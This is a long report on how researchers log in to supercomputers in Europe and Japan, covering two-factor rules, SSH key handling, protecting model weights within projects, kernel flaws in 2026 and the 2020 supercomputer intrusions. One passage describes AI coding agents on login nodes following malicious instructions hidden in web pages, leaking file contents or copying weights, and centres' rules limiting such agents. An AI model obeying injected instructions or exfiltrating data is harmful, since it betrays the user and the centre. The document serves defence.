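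That convenience makes security depend on the web login instead of the key. According to Visser, Jupyter-JSC can install a key automatically, without the user handling it. Nothing in the 2024 course restricted where participants could open their browsers, so a thief with the right password could probably start a session from anywhere, regardless of the "from" clause on the owner's own SSH key.

Jupyter-JSC users can sign in with their Jülich account or through Helmholtz AAI, the login system of the Helmholtz Association, a group of German research centres that includes Jülich. Helmholtz AAI relies on the user's home institution, much as LUMI does. In April 2026, GÉANT listed Jülich's "JSC login service" among the services connected to MyAccessID, but had no entry for BSC or MareNostrum 5.

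UNICORE, a third means of access, lets software submit jobs and move files on a user's behalf. JSC's introductory course covers it alongside SSH and Jupyter.

### Does either centre require a second factor?

Ordinary SSH logins to MareNostrum 5 probably did not require a second factor as of March 2026, when Stuttgart's notes were last updated. Neither those notes nor BSC's access instructions mention one. Under BSC's instructions, users connect with a username and password, or copy files with a single command. Anyone following them would get stuck at the first attempt if the login nodes also required a code from a phone. BSC may still ask for a second factor in some cases, and its staff VPN may have separate rules.

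Jülich offers an optional second factor for web logins. Jupyter-JSC describes an older version, in which users requested it from the Jupyter site, received an activation link by email and scanned a QR code with a phone app. The app produced a new one-time password every 30 seconds. A "Remember me" box let users skip the code for a week in the same browser, but a thief using the password on another computer would still have needed one.

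Jülich has since moved the setting. As of June 2026, users switched on the second factor in JuDoor, or in Helmholtz ID if they signed in that way, according to *2-Factor authentication*, the documentation of NFDI Jupyter, a German research service that shares Jülich's login. JuDoor is a better place for the setting, because a second factor switched on there can protect the page where users register keys as well as the Jupyter workspace. Users can turn it off with a current code or one of the reset codes they are told to print in JuDoor.

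It is less clear whether SSH logins require a code, because NFDI Jupyter covers only web logins. The JURECA course says that an SSH connection needs a key, some settings on the laptop, and a key and address registered with the supercomputer. Its sample login goes straight from the question about the server's fingerprint to the welcome message, without asking for a code. The sample doesn't show a request for the passphrase either, so it may leave steps out, but a course for beginners would probably mention a phone app if one were compulsory. The slides are dated March 2025 but include software from November 2025.

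| Way in | Second factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5, by SSH | Probably not required | No mention by BSC or the University of Stuttgart |
| JuDoor | Optional | NFDI Jupyter, June 2026 |
| Jupyter-JSC | Optional, through JuDoor or Helmholtz ID | NFDI Jupyter, June 2026 |
| JURECA, by SSH | Probably not required | Course by Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani |
| JUWELS and JUPITER, by SSH | Unclear | JURECA's rules may not apply |

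JUPITER's rules matter most, since it is the newest and largest of the Jülich machines and is meant for AI training. Inferring them from JURECA's rules would be risky, because a centre can easily set stricter conditions for a new machine. Users who have switched on the second factor in JuDoor also can't assume that it covers SSH. If JUPITER's login nodes accept a key alone, a thief with an unprotected key and a suitable address can log in without the phone code.

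EuroHPC may change how users of its share of JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 log in. EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026) announced a single login for several of its supercomputers. *MyEFP* (Lanzanova, 2026) describes it as using MyAccessID and short-lived SSH certificates. LUMI had earlier described the plan as a central access point to all EuroHPC systems, but it is unclear whether JUPITER or MareNostrum 5 has joined. If JUPITER does, researchers with time from EuroHPC could log in with a short-lived certificate, while colleagues with time from the German half could still use a key they uploaded to JuDoor years ago.

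## How do users reach ABCI and other Japanese supercomputers?

Users of ABCI 3.0, AIST's public supercomputer for AI, register SSH keys on the operator's own website, as users of the Jülich machines do. ABCI differs in who checks users' identities, and every SSH connection to it must pass through an extra machine. Several other Japanese centres have added a second authentication factor, though often at a different step from the SSH login.

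### How a group joins ABCI

ABCI gives computing time to projects, which it calls groups. Each group's "responsible person" applies on the ABCI User Portal and describes the research. ABCI promises an acceptance letter within 10 business days, but the review can take several months for some affiliations and purposes.

The responsible person must also check the identity of everyone on the list and confirm on ABCI's application form (*利用グループ申請*) that they have done so. An employee card with a photo counts if the employer vouches for the holder. Someone whose card has no photo also needs a copy of a passport, driving licence or similar document. AIST employees are exempt.

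At ABCI the applicant checks who the users are, whereas on LUMI a university vouches for them. The applicant probably knows the colleagues they list, so honest mistakes should be rare. But a dishonest applicant could list an accomplice under an invented name, and ABCI could not detect this from the form alone. ABCI separately screens people who live abroad or belong to a foreign organisation.

ABCI accounts come in three ranks. A user works on the machine. A user administrator can also add people to the group, including other administrators. The responsible person can add the same people and can promote a user to administrator. According to ABCI, an administrator can replace the responsible person.

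ABCI recommends that a group with outside partners appoint an administrator at each partner company, so a large group may have several administrator accounts. A thief who took over one of them could request an account for an accomplice. The operators would have to approve the request, but it would look like any other, and in practice they approve requests within two business days.

ABCI has no automatic link to users' employers, so the group's responsible person or an administrator is supposed to remove departed members "without delay". If they forget, the next reminder comes when the group makes its required yearly reapplication, and ABCI asks it to remove people who have graduated or left. The fiscal year ends on 31 March, so somebody who leaves in April could keep a working account for almost a year, or longer if nobody updates the list.

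### From an email to a registered key

Once ABCI approves the group, each member receives an email with a link. When the member opens the link and continues, ABCI sends a verification code to the same address. After entering the code, she makes a yearly declaration about her export-control status, accepts the user agreement and chooses a password. She then logs in to the portal again and registers her public key.

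The link and the code both go to the same mailbox, so anyone who can read her email that day could finish the registration in her place, much as at the MareNostrum 5 training school.

For later logins to the portal for the previous machine, ABCI 2.0, the user typed her account name, received a login link by email and then entered her password, according to ABCI's *User Portal*. She could register up to 10 public keys. If the new portal works the same way, a thief would need both her password and access to her email to add his own key.

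For its first two months, ABCI 3.0 had no portal for registering keys. Users emailed their public keys to the support team until 12 March 2025, and the new portal opened on 18 March (ABCI, 2025). Public keys are not secret, so it did no harm if somebody read one of these emails. But a forged email could have given an attacker access to a real user's account if staff believed it and added the attacker's key. It is unclear how staff checked who sent the emails.

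### Two steps through the access server

Users cannot connect directly to ABCI's login nodes, which it calls interactive nodes. They first log in to an access server, `as.v3.abci.ai`. For a user called alice whose private key is in the file `my_key`, the command is:

`ssh -L 50022:login:22 -i my_key alice@as.v3.abci.ai`

The `-L` option sets up a tunnel. SSH listens on port 50022 of the laptop and forwards anything that arrives there through the access server to port 22 on the machine called `login`. The access server offers no command line. It displays a short welcome message and ends the session if the user presses any key.

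The user leaves that window open and types a second command in another:

`ssh -p 50022 -i my_key alice@localhost`

`localhost` means the user's own laptop, so the laptop connects to itself and the tunnel carries the connection to the login node. The login node then goes through the whole key exchange again. ProxyJump, a feature of newer versions of SSH, does both steps at once. With a few lines in a settings file, the user only has to type `ssh abci`.

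The second session is encrypted from the laptop to the login node, so the access server forwards data it can't read. This holds only if the user is really connected to the login node, which the fingerprint check is meant to verify. In ABCI's sample session, the user enters "yes" at both fingerprint prompts.

The access server reduces what an attacker on the internet can reach. An attacker who finds a flaw in the login nodes' software has to get past the access server before exploiting it. The access server also gives the operators one place to record or cut off outside connections.

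ABCI's two-step login does very little against a stolen key. ABCI's examples use the same key file for both steps, so a thief who has the file and its passphrase, if it has one, passes both. The second step would protect more if it required something the thief had to steal separately. Using two different keys would hardly help if both were on the same laptop. ABCI's instructions also contain nothing like Jülich's "from" clause, and eligible users may connect from abroad.

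Tohoku University has a similar gateway. According to its *鍵ペアの作成とログイン方法*, the login server accepts only keys, while the machines behind it accept either a key or a password. A thief who has only the key can therefore use it at both steps, whereas requiring a password at the second step would stop him.

### ABCI in a browser

ABCI users can log in without SSH through Open OnDemand, a website that many supercomputing centres run. It opens a command line on a login node and shows the files in the user's home directory and her groups' directories. She signs in with her account name, her password and then an access code that arrives by email and works for 30 minutes, according to ABCI's *Open OnDemand*. The command line closes after 100 minutes of inactivity, or after 10 hours even if she is still using it.

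An attacker can't log in to this website with a stolen SSH key, or with the password alone, because it also requires an access code. The weak point is the user's mailbox. She gets her first Open OnDemand password from the User Portal, which can also issue a new one if she loses it. On the ABCI 2.0 portal, a user who had forgotten the portal password received a reset link by email and a temporary password in a separate message. If the current portal still works this way and both messages go to the same address, someone who controls her mailbox and knows her account name could reset the portal password, get a new Open OnDemand password and receive the access code. That person could then reach the group's files without access to her laptop. This is an inference from instructions for two generations of the machine, and nobody has reported such a case.

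### HPCI, the national shared system

Japan's High Performance Computing Infrastructure (HPCI) lets researchers use supercomputers at universities and national institutes through common procedures. JHPCN (2025), a network of eight university computing centres, describes how a project joins, a process that gives the project's members three identifiers.

| Identifier | Issued by | Purpose | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
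| HPCI-ID | HPCI's application website | Identifies a person in applications, even after a change of job | After 10 years, unless extended |
| HPCI account | A "primary centre" that the person chooses | Single login to HPCI's websites | When all of the person's projects have ended |
| Local account | The centre that runs the machine | User name on that machine | Under the centre's own rules |

Anyone with a suitable email address can get an HPCI-ID, though free addresses such as Gmail are not accepted. The website emails the applicant a link and displays the six-digit passcode needed to use it, so someone who only intercepts the email can't use the link. An attacker who controls the mailbox can still start a new request and see the passcode for it.

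The stricter check comes after HPCI has accepted the project. The project leader or a deputy shows photo identification to staff at a nearby centre, in person or on a video call, and hands in copies of the other members' documents. If a member's name or affiliation doesn't match what they registered, they get no HPCI account. Unlike ABCI, HPCI has people outside the project look at the documents, although for most members they see only photocopies.

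Japanese universities also have a national identity federation, GakuNin, run by the National Institute of Informatics and equivalent to Denmark's WAYF. HPCI's login uses Shibboleth, a program common in such federations, but primary centres issue the HPCI accounts. A researcher therefore seems to log in to HPCI with a separate account, and closing her university login would not by itself close her HPCI account.

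### From 12-hour certificates to tokens

For years HPCI users could reach the machines by obtaining a short-lived "proxy certificate" and presenting it when they connected. This arrangement was based on a system called GSI (Grid Security Infrastructure). *Solutions to the issues in system operation of HPCI authentication infrastructure*, by Ishii, Sakane and Aida, describes the arrangement at the time HPCI entered its second phase in April 2017.

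Osaka University gave its Windows users eight steps for this. They installed a special version of SSH inside a software container, downloaded a proxy certificate and connected with the `gsissh` command. In Osaka's example, a new certificate had just under 12 hours left, so a stolen copy would stop working within that time.

ABCI 2.0 was also part of the system. According to ABCI, HPCI users logged in to a separate access server with a proxy certificate, then connected from there to a login node with ordinary SSH.

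HPCI ended GSI logins at 9:00 on 25 March 2025. The National Institute of Informatics announced in *HPCI Certification Authority* that it would revoke every certificate the system had issued, and told users to switch to Shibboleth and OAuth. OAuth is a widely used web standard in which a login service issues tokens, short pieces of signed data that other services accept as proof of a login. Osaka University now has HPCI users log in to its OCTOPUS machine this way.

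HPCI runs a "JWT server" for this purpose. Gfarm's *Technical Overview*, which documents a file system for large research machines, explains how a server of this kind works, and HPCI's is presumably similar:

1. The user logs in once in a web browser.
2. The server obtains a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens.
3. It encrypts the refresh token, stores it and shows the user a passphrase. It does not keep a copy of the passphrase.
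4. A program on the user's computer sends the passphrase to the server whenever the access token is about to expire, and gets a new one.

This is convenient for jobs that run for days. A stolen access token soon stops working, as a proxy certificate did, but a thief who gets the passphrase could keep requesting new tokens until the refresh token expires. Operators could still stop this thief more easily than one with an SSH key, because every renewal goes through one server, where they can delete the refresh token.

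None of this helps if the same account also accepts an ordinary key. According to the second edition of Tohoku University's *ログイン方法と HPCI共用ストレージの利用方法* (2020), HPCI users there could choose between public key, GSI and OAuth in April 2024, so removing GSI would leave the key login in place.

### Fugaku's client certificate

Fugaku is the best-known machine in HPCI. RIKEN, a national research institute, runs it in Kobe. According to RIKEN R-CCS's *Overview*, users need a client certificate for the Fugaku website and an SSH key for the login node.

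A client certificate identifies a person to a website, so a browser without it can't open the site. It is different from an SSH certificate, which a login node checks. According to RIKEN R-CCS's *産業界向け「富岳」利用マニュアル* (2025), a manual for companies, a user first gets an HPCI-ID, then applies for a project, receives an account, and installs the client certificate. The user can then use the website and log in to Fugaku with a local account.

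RIKEN emails the certificate in a file that also contains its private key. It sends the file's passphrase separately, in writing or as a PDF, according to RIKEN R-CCS's *Client Certification Installation*. Unlike a private SSH key, this key also sits in the user's mailbox, protected only by the passphrase. A thief who has read the user's email still needs the passphrase if it arrived by post, but may already have it if it came as a PDF to the same mailbox.

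RIKEN R-CCS's *Accessing steps to the Fugaku website* implies that users also register their SSH public keys on that website. The client certificate therefore makes it harder for a thief to add his own key, but it doesn't stop him from logging in over SSH with a user's stolen private key if the matching public key is already registered.

### Which step does the second factor protect?

Users of Kyushu University's supercomputer Genkai also need a one-time password to register an SSH key. They enter it along with their regular password when they log in to a portal, according to the university's *Registering SSH Public Key*. In July 2024, users logging in over SSH entered only their key's passphrase, which their own laptop checked, according to the university's *How to log in from macOS and Linux*. A thief with a key that had no passphrase would therefore not have needed a one-time password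 to log in.

TSUBAME 4, at the Institute of Science Tokyo, applies its second factor to browser access. Users log in to its Open OnDemand website with a password and an emailed code, or with a registered "security key", which can be a laptop or phone that checks a fingerprint, face or PIN. TSUBAME Computing Services' *Open OnDemandの利用の手引き* (2025) presents the security key as the faster choice. Users who lose the key can still log in with the password and emailed code, so a thief with access to a user's password and mailbox presumably can too. The guide also warns that anyone who enters a user's name can see the labels of that user's registered devices, and advises against putting personal details in the labels.

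Users log in to TSUBAME over SSH with a key. The TSUBAME portal adds each new key to the `authorized_keys` file in the user's home directory, and to delete a key, users have to log in and edit that file, according to TSUBAME's *Management of user information*.

Miyabi, which the universities of Tokyo and Tsukuba run together, requires users to enter a code from a phone app when they log in to the portal where they register keys, and another each time they log in over SSH. They set up the app separately for each, and the codes aren't interchangeable, according to JCAHPC's *Miyabi へのログイン* (2025). A thief who has copied a user's key still needs the user's phone or the secret stored on it. Users must contact support to set up the app again, so a thief who controls a user's email account can't automatically get past this step, though he could try to fool the staff.

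This matters because some people keep their Miyabi keys in risky places. Qiskit Community's *SSH Connection Setup for MDX and Miyabi-C with Git Configuration*, a tutorial for one group of users, tells them to create the private key on another server rather than their own computer. An intruder on that server might copy many people's keys at once, but would still need a code to log in. Miyabi's own training courses give participants a free account for a month. University of Tokyo's *お試しアカウント付き並列プログラミング講習会の手引き「Miyabiへのログイン方法」* (2025) tells them to install security updates and scan their laptops for viruses first, or not to take part.

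| Machine | Registering a key | Login over SSH | Access in a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | Emailed link and password, if it works like ABCI 2.0 | Key only, used twice | Password and emailed code |
| Fugaku | Client certificate | Key | Client certificate for the website |
| TSUBAME 4 | Unclear | Key | Password and emailed code, or security key |
| Genkai (Kyushu) | Password and one-time password | Key only, as of July 2024 | Unclear |
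| Miyabi | Password and one-time password | Key and one-time password | Unclear |
| Kyoto University | Unclear | Key only | Password and one-time password |

Kyoto's engineers chose browser access through Open OnDemand because beginners found SSH keys difficult. Open OnDemand normally relies on a password, which the engineers considered too weak, so they made one-time passwords compulsory on the website using Keycloak, a free login server (Toda, Tohyama and colleagues, *Deployment of Open OnDemand and multi-factor authentication with Keycloak*).

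They also found a gap in the usual way of setting up the phone app. By default, Keycloak lets a new user register a phone as soon as she enters her password. A thief who has the password and gets there first can register his own phone and use it as the second factor. Kyoto therefore sends a six-digit code to the email address it confirmed when the user applied, before letting her register a phone. It does the same when somebody loses a phone. This protects against a thief who has only the password, but an attacker with access to both the password and the mailbox could still replace her phone with his.

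Kyoto launched the new system as a trial on 13 June 2025, and 31 people had used it by September. Toda and colleagues put that at under 5% of the centre's users, which means there are more than 620 in all. Anyone with a registered key could still log in over SSH without a code.

### How Japan differs from Europe

Japanese and European centres differ most clearly in how they protect browser access. ABCI, TSUBAME 4 and Kyoto all require something besides a password. At Jülich a second factor is optional, and on LUMI the requirement depends on the user's university. However, the Japanese centres often send the extra code by email, and a mailbox is easier to take over remotely than a phone app or a hardware key.

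Japanese supercomputers have no common standard for SSH logins. Miyabi requires a code, but ABCI, the Japanese machine built for AI training, requires only a key. Ordinary key logins to LUMI don't require a code either, and logins to MareNostrum 5 probably don't. ABCI's access server keeps its login nodes off the open internet, while users can connect directly to the login nodes of LUMI and MareNostrum 5.

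Japanese centres also rely more on documents that project leaders collect, and less on university logins. They avoid LUMI's long struggle to get universities to report how well they had checked people, but they depend on project leaders to check the documents honestly and to remove people who leave.

Japan's HPCI used certificates that expired after 12 hours until 2025, when it replaced them with tokens. It had introduced these certificates well before the EuroHPC Federation Platform adopted short-lived SSH certificates. HPCI users at Tohoku could choose an ordinary key instead of a short-lived credential.

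## What can a user reach once logged in?

A user's projects determine most of what she can read once logged in. These machines generally use one membership list for both computing time and file access, so someone who joined a project only to clean up training data can usually open the finished model too.

### How a project becomes a group

Each LUMI project has an identifier, such as `project_465` followed by six more digits. According to the LUMI User Support Team, this identifier is also the name of a Linux group, a list of accounts that the operating system keeps. When a project leader adds a colleague in the portal, CSC's scripts add the colleague's account to the group, creating the account first if necessary. A user may belong to several groups, because LUMI also sets up projects for training courses.

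Every file on the machine has an owner and a group, with separate permissions that set whether the owner, the group and everybody else can read, write or run it. On LUMI, all members of a project can access its shared directories, but only the owner can access a home directory (LUMI, 2026). Members can restrict their own files further but cannot open them to people outside the project.

The scheduler keeps its own record of each project, called an account, and charges computing time to it. In the JURECA course at Jülich, job scripts contain the line `--account=training2609`, next to the comment "Who pays?". At RWTH Aachen, project leaders and their designated contacts can cancel or edit jobs that other members submitted under the project's account.

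File permissions usually have no such ranks. Puhuri distinguishes between a principal investigator (PI, the project leader), co-PIs and ordinary members, but the 2021 design by Adomeit and colleagues also merges all three into one list of members for CSC, so the leader and the newest student end up in the same group. This suits most research, because a project is meant to be one piece of work by people who share their data.

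The important decision is therefore whom to admit. At LUMI, both the PI and a co-PI can add members, but the PI must ensure that someone has checked each new member's identity. At Jülich, users ask to join a project and the PI must accept them. At BSC, members can share files within their group, but support staff ask for the group leader's approval before giving an outsider access.

### Forty members, five of whom need the weights

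In an invented example, forty people work on a language model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights). Some collect text, some write training code and some test the results, but only five need the final weights.

At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB. According to its user guide, LUMI gives each project 50 GB of persistent storage by default and 50 TB of "scratch" space for large working files, so the weights would probably be in scratch. Unless somebody changes the permissions, all 40 project members can copy them.

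The owner of the file can remove the group's access with one command, but then the other four can't open it either. The three sets of permissions can't be set for just five members of the group. A straightforward solution is to create a second project for those five, which gets its own group and storage. They would also have to move the checkpoints there. These are copies of the weights saved during training, and the last few may be nearly as good as the finished model.

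At the 2% yearly theft rate invented earlier, the chance that a thief gets at least one account that can read the weights within a year is

1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup> ≈ 55% with 40 members, and 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 10% with five.

A resource allocator has to approve the smaller project, and somebody has to keep a second membership list up to date. The testers also can't run the model themselves, because that requires read access to the weights. One of the five could instead run it as a service that accepts questions and returns answers. Jülich already does this for other models with Blablador, a chatbot service for the Helmholtz Association.

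Separate storage doesn't help if the five keep running programs that the other 35 can change. A program runs with the rights of whoever starts it, so if a thief altered a shared script and one of the five ran it, the script could read the weights. The five also need their own copy of the code.

### When a member leaves

Suppose one of the 40 takes a job with a competitor. Under LUMI's terms, her right to use the machine ends when she leaves her employer, unless the PI lets her continue. She is supposed to hand over her files to another member. The terms also require the PI to keep the membership list current "at all times", so the PI has to remember to remove her.

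The removal then reaches LUMI through the same scheduled scripts as a new key, so it probably also takes an hour or two. An older guide from TU Dresden gives a delay of only five minutes, but it also describes a link that lets people add themselves to a project or reactivate their membership. Each link works for two weeks, so a removed member who still had a working link might have been able to return.

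A user who has been removed from a group may still be logged in, and her open session can keep the group's access rights until it ends. This is because Linux normally assigns groups when a session starts, which is also why RWTH Aachen tells new members to reconnect before using their group's files. In an urgent case, the PI should also ask the centre to end the removed user's sessions and jobs.

Removing her from one project doesn't delete her SSH key, and she can still log in if she belongs to another project. She can also still reach any copy of the weights she put in the other project's storage. Her home directory holds only 20 GB, which is too small for this model but enough for one with nearly 10 billion parameters at two bytes each.

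Deleting a key centrally can also fail to block its use. Before NEMO corrected its settings in January 2026, a user could have kept logging in with a key that staff had deleted from the central register if a copy was listed in her home directory.

A project member who leaves keeps her access until after the project ends, unless someone removes her. When the project ends, LUMI stops accepting its jobs, but members can log in and read its data for another 90 days, according to an email reproduced in the LUMI User Support Team's *Answers to frequent user complaints*. Someone who left two months into a one-year project could still copy the weights up to about 13 months later. The 90 days give researchers time to retrieve their results, but a project with valuable weights would do better to delete or move them before it ends.

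Other centres have different timetables. ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer, usually retires a project one month after it ends, or two months if it ran for more than a year, and then deals with its users' accounts. It also asks users once a year to confirm their email address and may remove those who don't reply. This should catch some people who have changed jobs, since they often lose their old mailbox. At Aachen, an account's expiry date isn't necessarily tied to any project, according to RWTH Aachen's *Access for externals*. On Jülich's experimental DEEP system, a finished project usually disappears from JuDoor "after a while", and its members lose access unless they join another project.

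### Many users on one operating system

LUMI has four login nodes for SSH, and all users on the same node share one copy of Linux. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks a file's permissions each time a program opens the file. The administrator account, called root, can bypass those checks.

On 30 April 2026, centres across Europe and Japan closed their login nodes because of a kernel flaw, nicknamed Copy Fail, that let anyone with an ordinary account become an administrator. According to Heidelberg University's *Service announcement* (2026), machines with many users were particularly at risk. OSG (2026), an American research-computing consortium, told its members that the flaw affected kernels built since 2017 and that a working demonstration was already public.

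With a flaw like this, a thief who wants the weights in the example no longer needs an account that belongs to the project. Once he has administrator rights on a login node, he can act as any of its users and read what they can read, so an account from a one-day training course would do. The second project with only five members would not stop him. LUMI had over 7,000 users at one point, and at the invented rate of 2% a year, thieves would take about 140 accounts a year.

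He could also read what other people typed or replace the programs they use. SCITAS's *Security Update* (2026), from the computing team at the Swiss university EPFL, lists stolen data, impersonation and malicious software as the dangers. SCITAS found no sign of a break-in but still checked its installed software and changed all its passwords and some certificates.

Centres handled running jobs differently. LUMI's *login nodes and the web interface are in maintenance mode* describes a closure of about three and a half hours, in which staff ended every login session but let jobs continue. LRZ closed the login nodes of its AI systems for eight hours and terminated all jobs, according to its *Unscheduled Maintenance, 30 Apr 2026* (2026). *Access restored for Leonardo and DCGP back in production* (2026), from the Italian centre CINECA, describes how it also interrupted every job on its supercomputer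 Leonardo to restart the compute nodes. Stopping jobs wastes days of work for some users. But a job runs a program the user chose, on a compute node that may have the same flaw as the login nodes. If staff close only the login nodes, a job could still exploit that flaw until they have protected the compute nodes too.

By 11 May, Hamburg University of Technology had shut down its cluster because of the third serious flaw in three weeks, according to TUHH's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026). LUMI closed again on 6 July and reopened more than two and a half days later. That evening, another critical flaw was disclosed, and CSC began patching again. CSC had no indication that anyone had broken in, according to LUMI's *Security maintenance on compute nodes*.

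An official fix can take too long to arrive. NHR@FAU, the centre in Erlangen, took all its systems offline on 8 July, after many other centres had done the same. By the next morning, it had built its own patched kernel for some of its systems (NHR@FAU, 2026).

The scheduler can have similar flaws. In February 2026, RWTH Aachen replaced a secret key used by Munge, a program that tells the scheduler which user submitted a job. A flaw could have exposed the key, and anyone who stole it might have submitted jobs under other users' names. *Security Update and Cluster Maintenance for Munge* (RWTH Aachen, 2026) asked users to check their job lists for jobs they didn't recognise.

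### What a login session reveals about other machines

Many researchers use several supercomputers and want to log in directly from one to another. Agent forwarding lets them do this while the private key stays in the key agent on their laptop. The login node can request signatures from the agent and use them to log in elsewhere on the user's behalf.

An intruder with administrator rights on the login node can make the same requests while she is connected. He never gets a copy of her key, but he can log in as her on other machines that accept it. Her passphrase doesn't protect her, because she has already unlocked the agent. *Key Authentication*, from the German heavy-ion research centre GSI, advises users to avoid forwarding if possible. But some systems need it. The University of Giessen requires an agent for people who pass through its gateway, which has no home directories for storing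 keys.

ABCI users can choose ProxyJump, which is usually safer than SSH agent forwarding. The laptop itself logs in to the second machine, and the first machine has no access to the laptop's SSH agent.

Saved connection settings also help an intruder. A typical entry contains a machine's address, the username and the location of the key file. If a user keeps these settings on a login node, an intruder can read them to find out where else she has accounts. If she has also copied her private key there, he may be able to log in to those accounts. LuxProvide's *Hands-on* (2026) tells users to create a separate key pair for each account on each machine, so that they can block one pair without losing the others.

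Settings can also skip the confirmation of unfamiliar server keys. In the JURECA course, Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani give participants an optional entry that does this for connections to compute nodes. The risk is small inside Jülich's own network, but a user who copied the entry for machines elsewhere would lose the protection against impostor servers.

### Remote editors and AI agents

Many users now connect the code editor on their laptop to the supercomputer. Part of VS Code, a popular editor, then runs on the login node, along with any AI coding agents the user has added to it, according to Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC*. These agents use a language model to decide which commands to run. They have the user's permissions, so they can read any model weights the user can.

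Jülich teaches VS Code in its course, and LUMI also offers it in the web interface. LUMI's *AI agent guide* allows agents but makes users responsible for everything their agents do. It recommends running agents in a container, which limits the files they can open, and tells users never to process confidential data with an agent. An agent may send file contents to the company that provides the language model, follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or install a malicious package. On a shared node, other users may be able to see some of the commands it runs.

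LUMI lets users run an agent on their own workstation, even if they keep their SSH keys there, but it counts giving a key or password to an agent on a third-party system as sharing credentials. The login node can't distinguish between the two cases.

Two American universities are stricter. Clemson University's *AI code assistants* bans these assistants from login nodes and tells users to start them on compute nodes. This protects the login nodes from heavy use, but the assistants can still open the same project files. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* permits agents if the user reviews and approves their commands, and prohibits unattended ones. A user who reads each command before approving it would have a chance to notice an agent copying the weights.

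### Can the machine send data out?

Someone who can read the weights still has to get them off the supercomputer. Centres differ on whether they allow their machines to open connections to the internet.

At Jülich, users can reach the internet from login nodes but not from compute nodes. Strube and Khalfaoui-Hassani demonstrate this with a job that tries to download pictures of cats and dogs and fails when the connection times out. Participants then run the download on the login node and submit the job again. Clemson's rule about running agents on compute nodes would be awkward at Jülich, because the agents couldn't reach a language model on the internet.

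LUMI is more open. Its *Changes after the update of January 2026* reports that staff restored outgoing internet access from the compute nodes after that update, so a training job could upload its own results. Only the web interface servers block outgoing connections by default.

| System | Outgoing from login nodes | Outgoing from compute nodes | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JURECA (Jülich) | Allowed | Blocked | Course material, apparently for 2026 |
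| LUMI | Allowed, except from web-interface servers | Allowed | January and June 2026 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Blocked for ordinary users | Blocked | Vicente, 2025 |
| SuperMUC-NG (LRZ) | Blocked | Presumably blocked | May 2026 |
| Linux Cluster (LRZ) | SSH blocked on its usual port | Unclear | June 2025 |

BSC's older FAQ gives the same rule as Vicente. For SuperMUC-NG, LRZ's Jupyter FAQ confirms that the firewall prevents direct downloads from the internet.

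These blocks apply to connections that start on the supercomputer. A user can still connect from her laptop and copy files in either direction, and both centres tell her to do so. BSC has special transfer machines for this, with no time limit on downloads. LRZ explains how to make a directory on the supercomputer appear as a folder on the laptop, and how to route a blocked connection through the laptop if a program needs it.

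Blocking outgoing connections helps against malicious software that gets in without a stolen login, such as a bad package that a member or her AI agent installs. The software might read the weights but have no direct way to send them out. The block does little against someone with a member's stolen key, who can download the weights just as she would.

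## What happened in the 2020 attacks on European supercomputers?

In May 2020, intruders used stolen SSH credentials to break into supercomputers in several European countries. The first closures became public on 11 May. SecurityWeek reported that EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that ran Britain's national supercomputer ARCHER (the predecessor of ARCHER2), stopped all logins that day because of a "security exploitation" on its login nodes. bwHPC, the joint computing service of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, announced the same day that five machines were unavailable. Its *IT security incident* lists them as bwUniCluster 2.0, ForHLR II, JUSTUS, BinAC and Hawk. By 14 May, Jülich, LRZ and the Swiss national centre CSCS had closed too.

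| Centre and machine | Logins stopped | Logins restored | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPCC, Edinburgh: ARCHER | 11 May | 21 May | 10 days |
| KIT, Karlsruhe: bwUniCluster 2.0 and ForHLR II | 11 May | Mid-June, with restrictions | About five weeks |
| HLRS, Stuttgart: Hawk | 11 May | Unclear; still closed in late May | At least two weeks |
| University of Bath: Balena | 13 May | 22 May | 9 days |
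| Jülich: JUWELS, JURECA and JUDAC | By 14 May | Unclear | Unclear |
| LRZ, near Munich: all supercomputers | 14 May | After 1 June, daytime only | At least 18 days |
| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | By 27 May | Up to 13 days |
| TU Dresden: Taurus | Mid-May | Unclear; still closed in late May | Unclear |

After ARCHER and LRZ closed their logins, jobs kept running, but users couldn't fetch the results. Some of the lost time was meant for coronavirus research, and Aachen lent its machine while parts of Jülich were unavailable, according to RWTH Aachen's *CLAIX-2018 contributes to the Sars-CoV-2 research*.

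### Confirmed break-ins and rumours

Several operators confirmed break-ins. Dieter Kranzlmüller, LRZ's director, said in LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020) that someone had "penetrated our systems and manipulated them". CSCS (2020) reported illegal access in a notice of 16 May, though the Swiss weather forecasts it also computes were unaffected. Edinburgh confirmed the intrusion on ARCHER, and KIT told its users that the attackers had used stolen accounts to get in, according to BornCity's *Many super Computers in Europe down after hack*. Jülich at first confirmed only a "security incident". Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reports that Patrick Beuth, a journalist at *Der Spiegel*, counted at least nine affected supercomputers in Germany.

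Italy was also affected, although the dates are uncertain. CINECA's undated notice *All the systems are at the moment under recovery* confirms unauthorised access to some accounts on its Marconi and Galileo machines. CINECA had investigated after an alert from PRACE, the European supercomputing partnership.

Some centres closed without having found an intruder. The operators of Isambard, a machine shared by universities in the west of England, took it offline but saw no evidence that an intruder had accessed it, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Aachen believed its systems were unaffected and kept them open.

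The claim that a supercomputer in Barcelona had also shut down remained a rumour. It came from Felix von Leitner, a German security blogger, and ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* described it as unconfirmed. On 29 May, Spain's national cybersecurity institute listed cases in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom, but none in Spain (INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020)). The institute was well placed to hear of a break-in at the country's main supercomputing centre, though it did not explicitly deny one.

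### How one stolen account led to the next centre

Researchers often start on a small university machine and move up to regional and national ones, keeping an account on each. Many had left a private key on the first machine so they could log in to the next one from there and copy data across.

An intruder who got into that first account could copy the key. He could find machines to try it on in the user's saved connection settings and in the list SSH keeps of machines she had connected to. If the key had no passphrase, he could log in to the next centre straight away. TU Dresden's *Security Restrictions* calls direct SSH access between centres the "spreading vector" of the incident.

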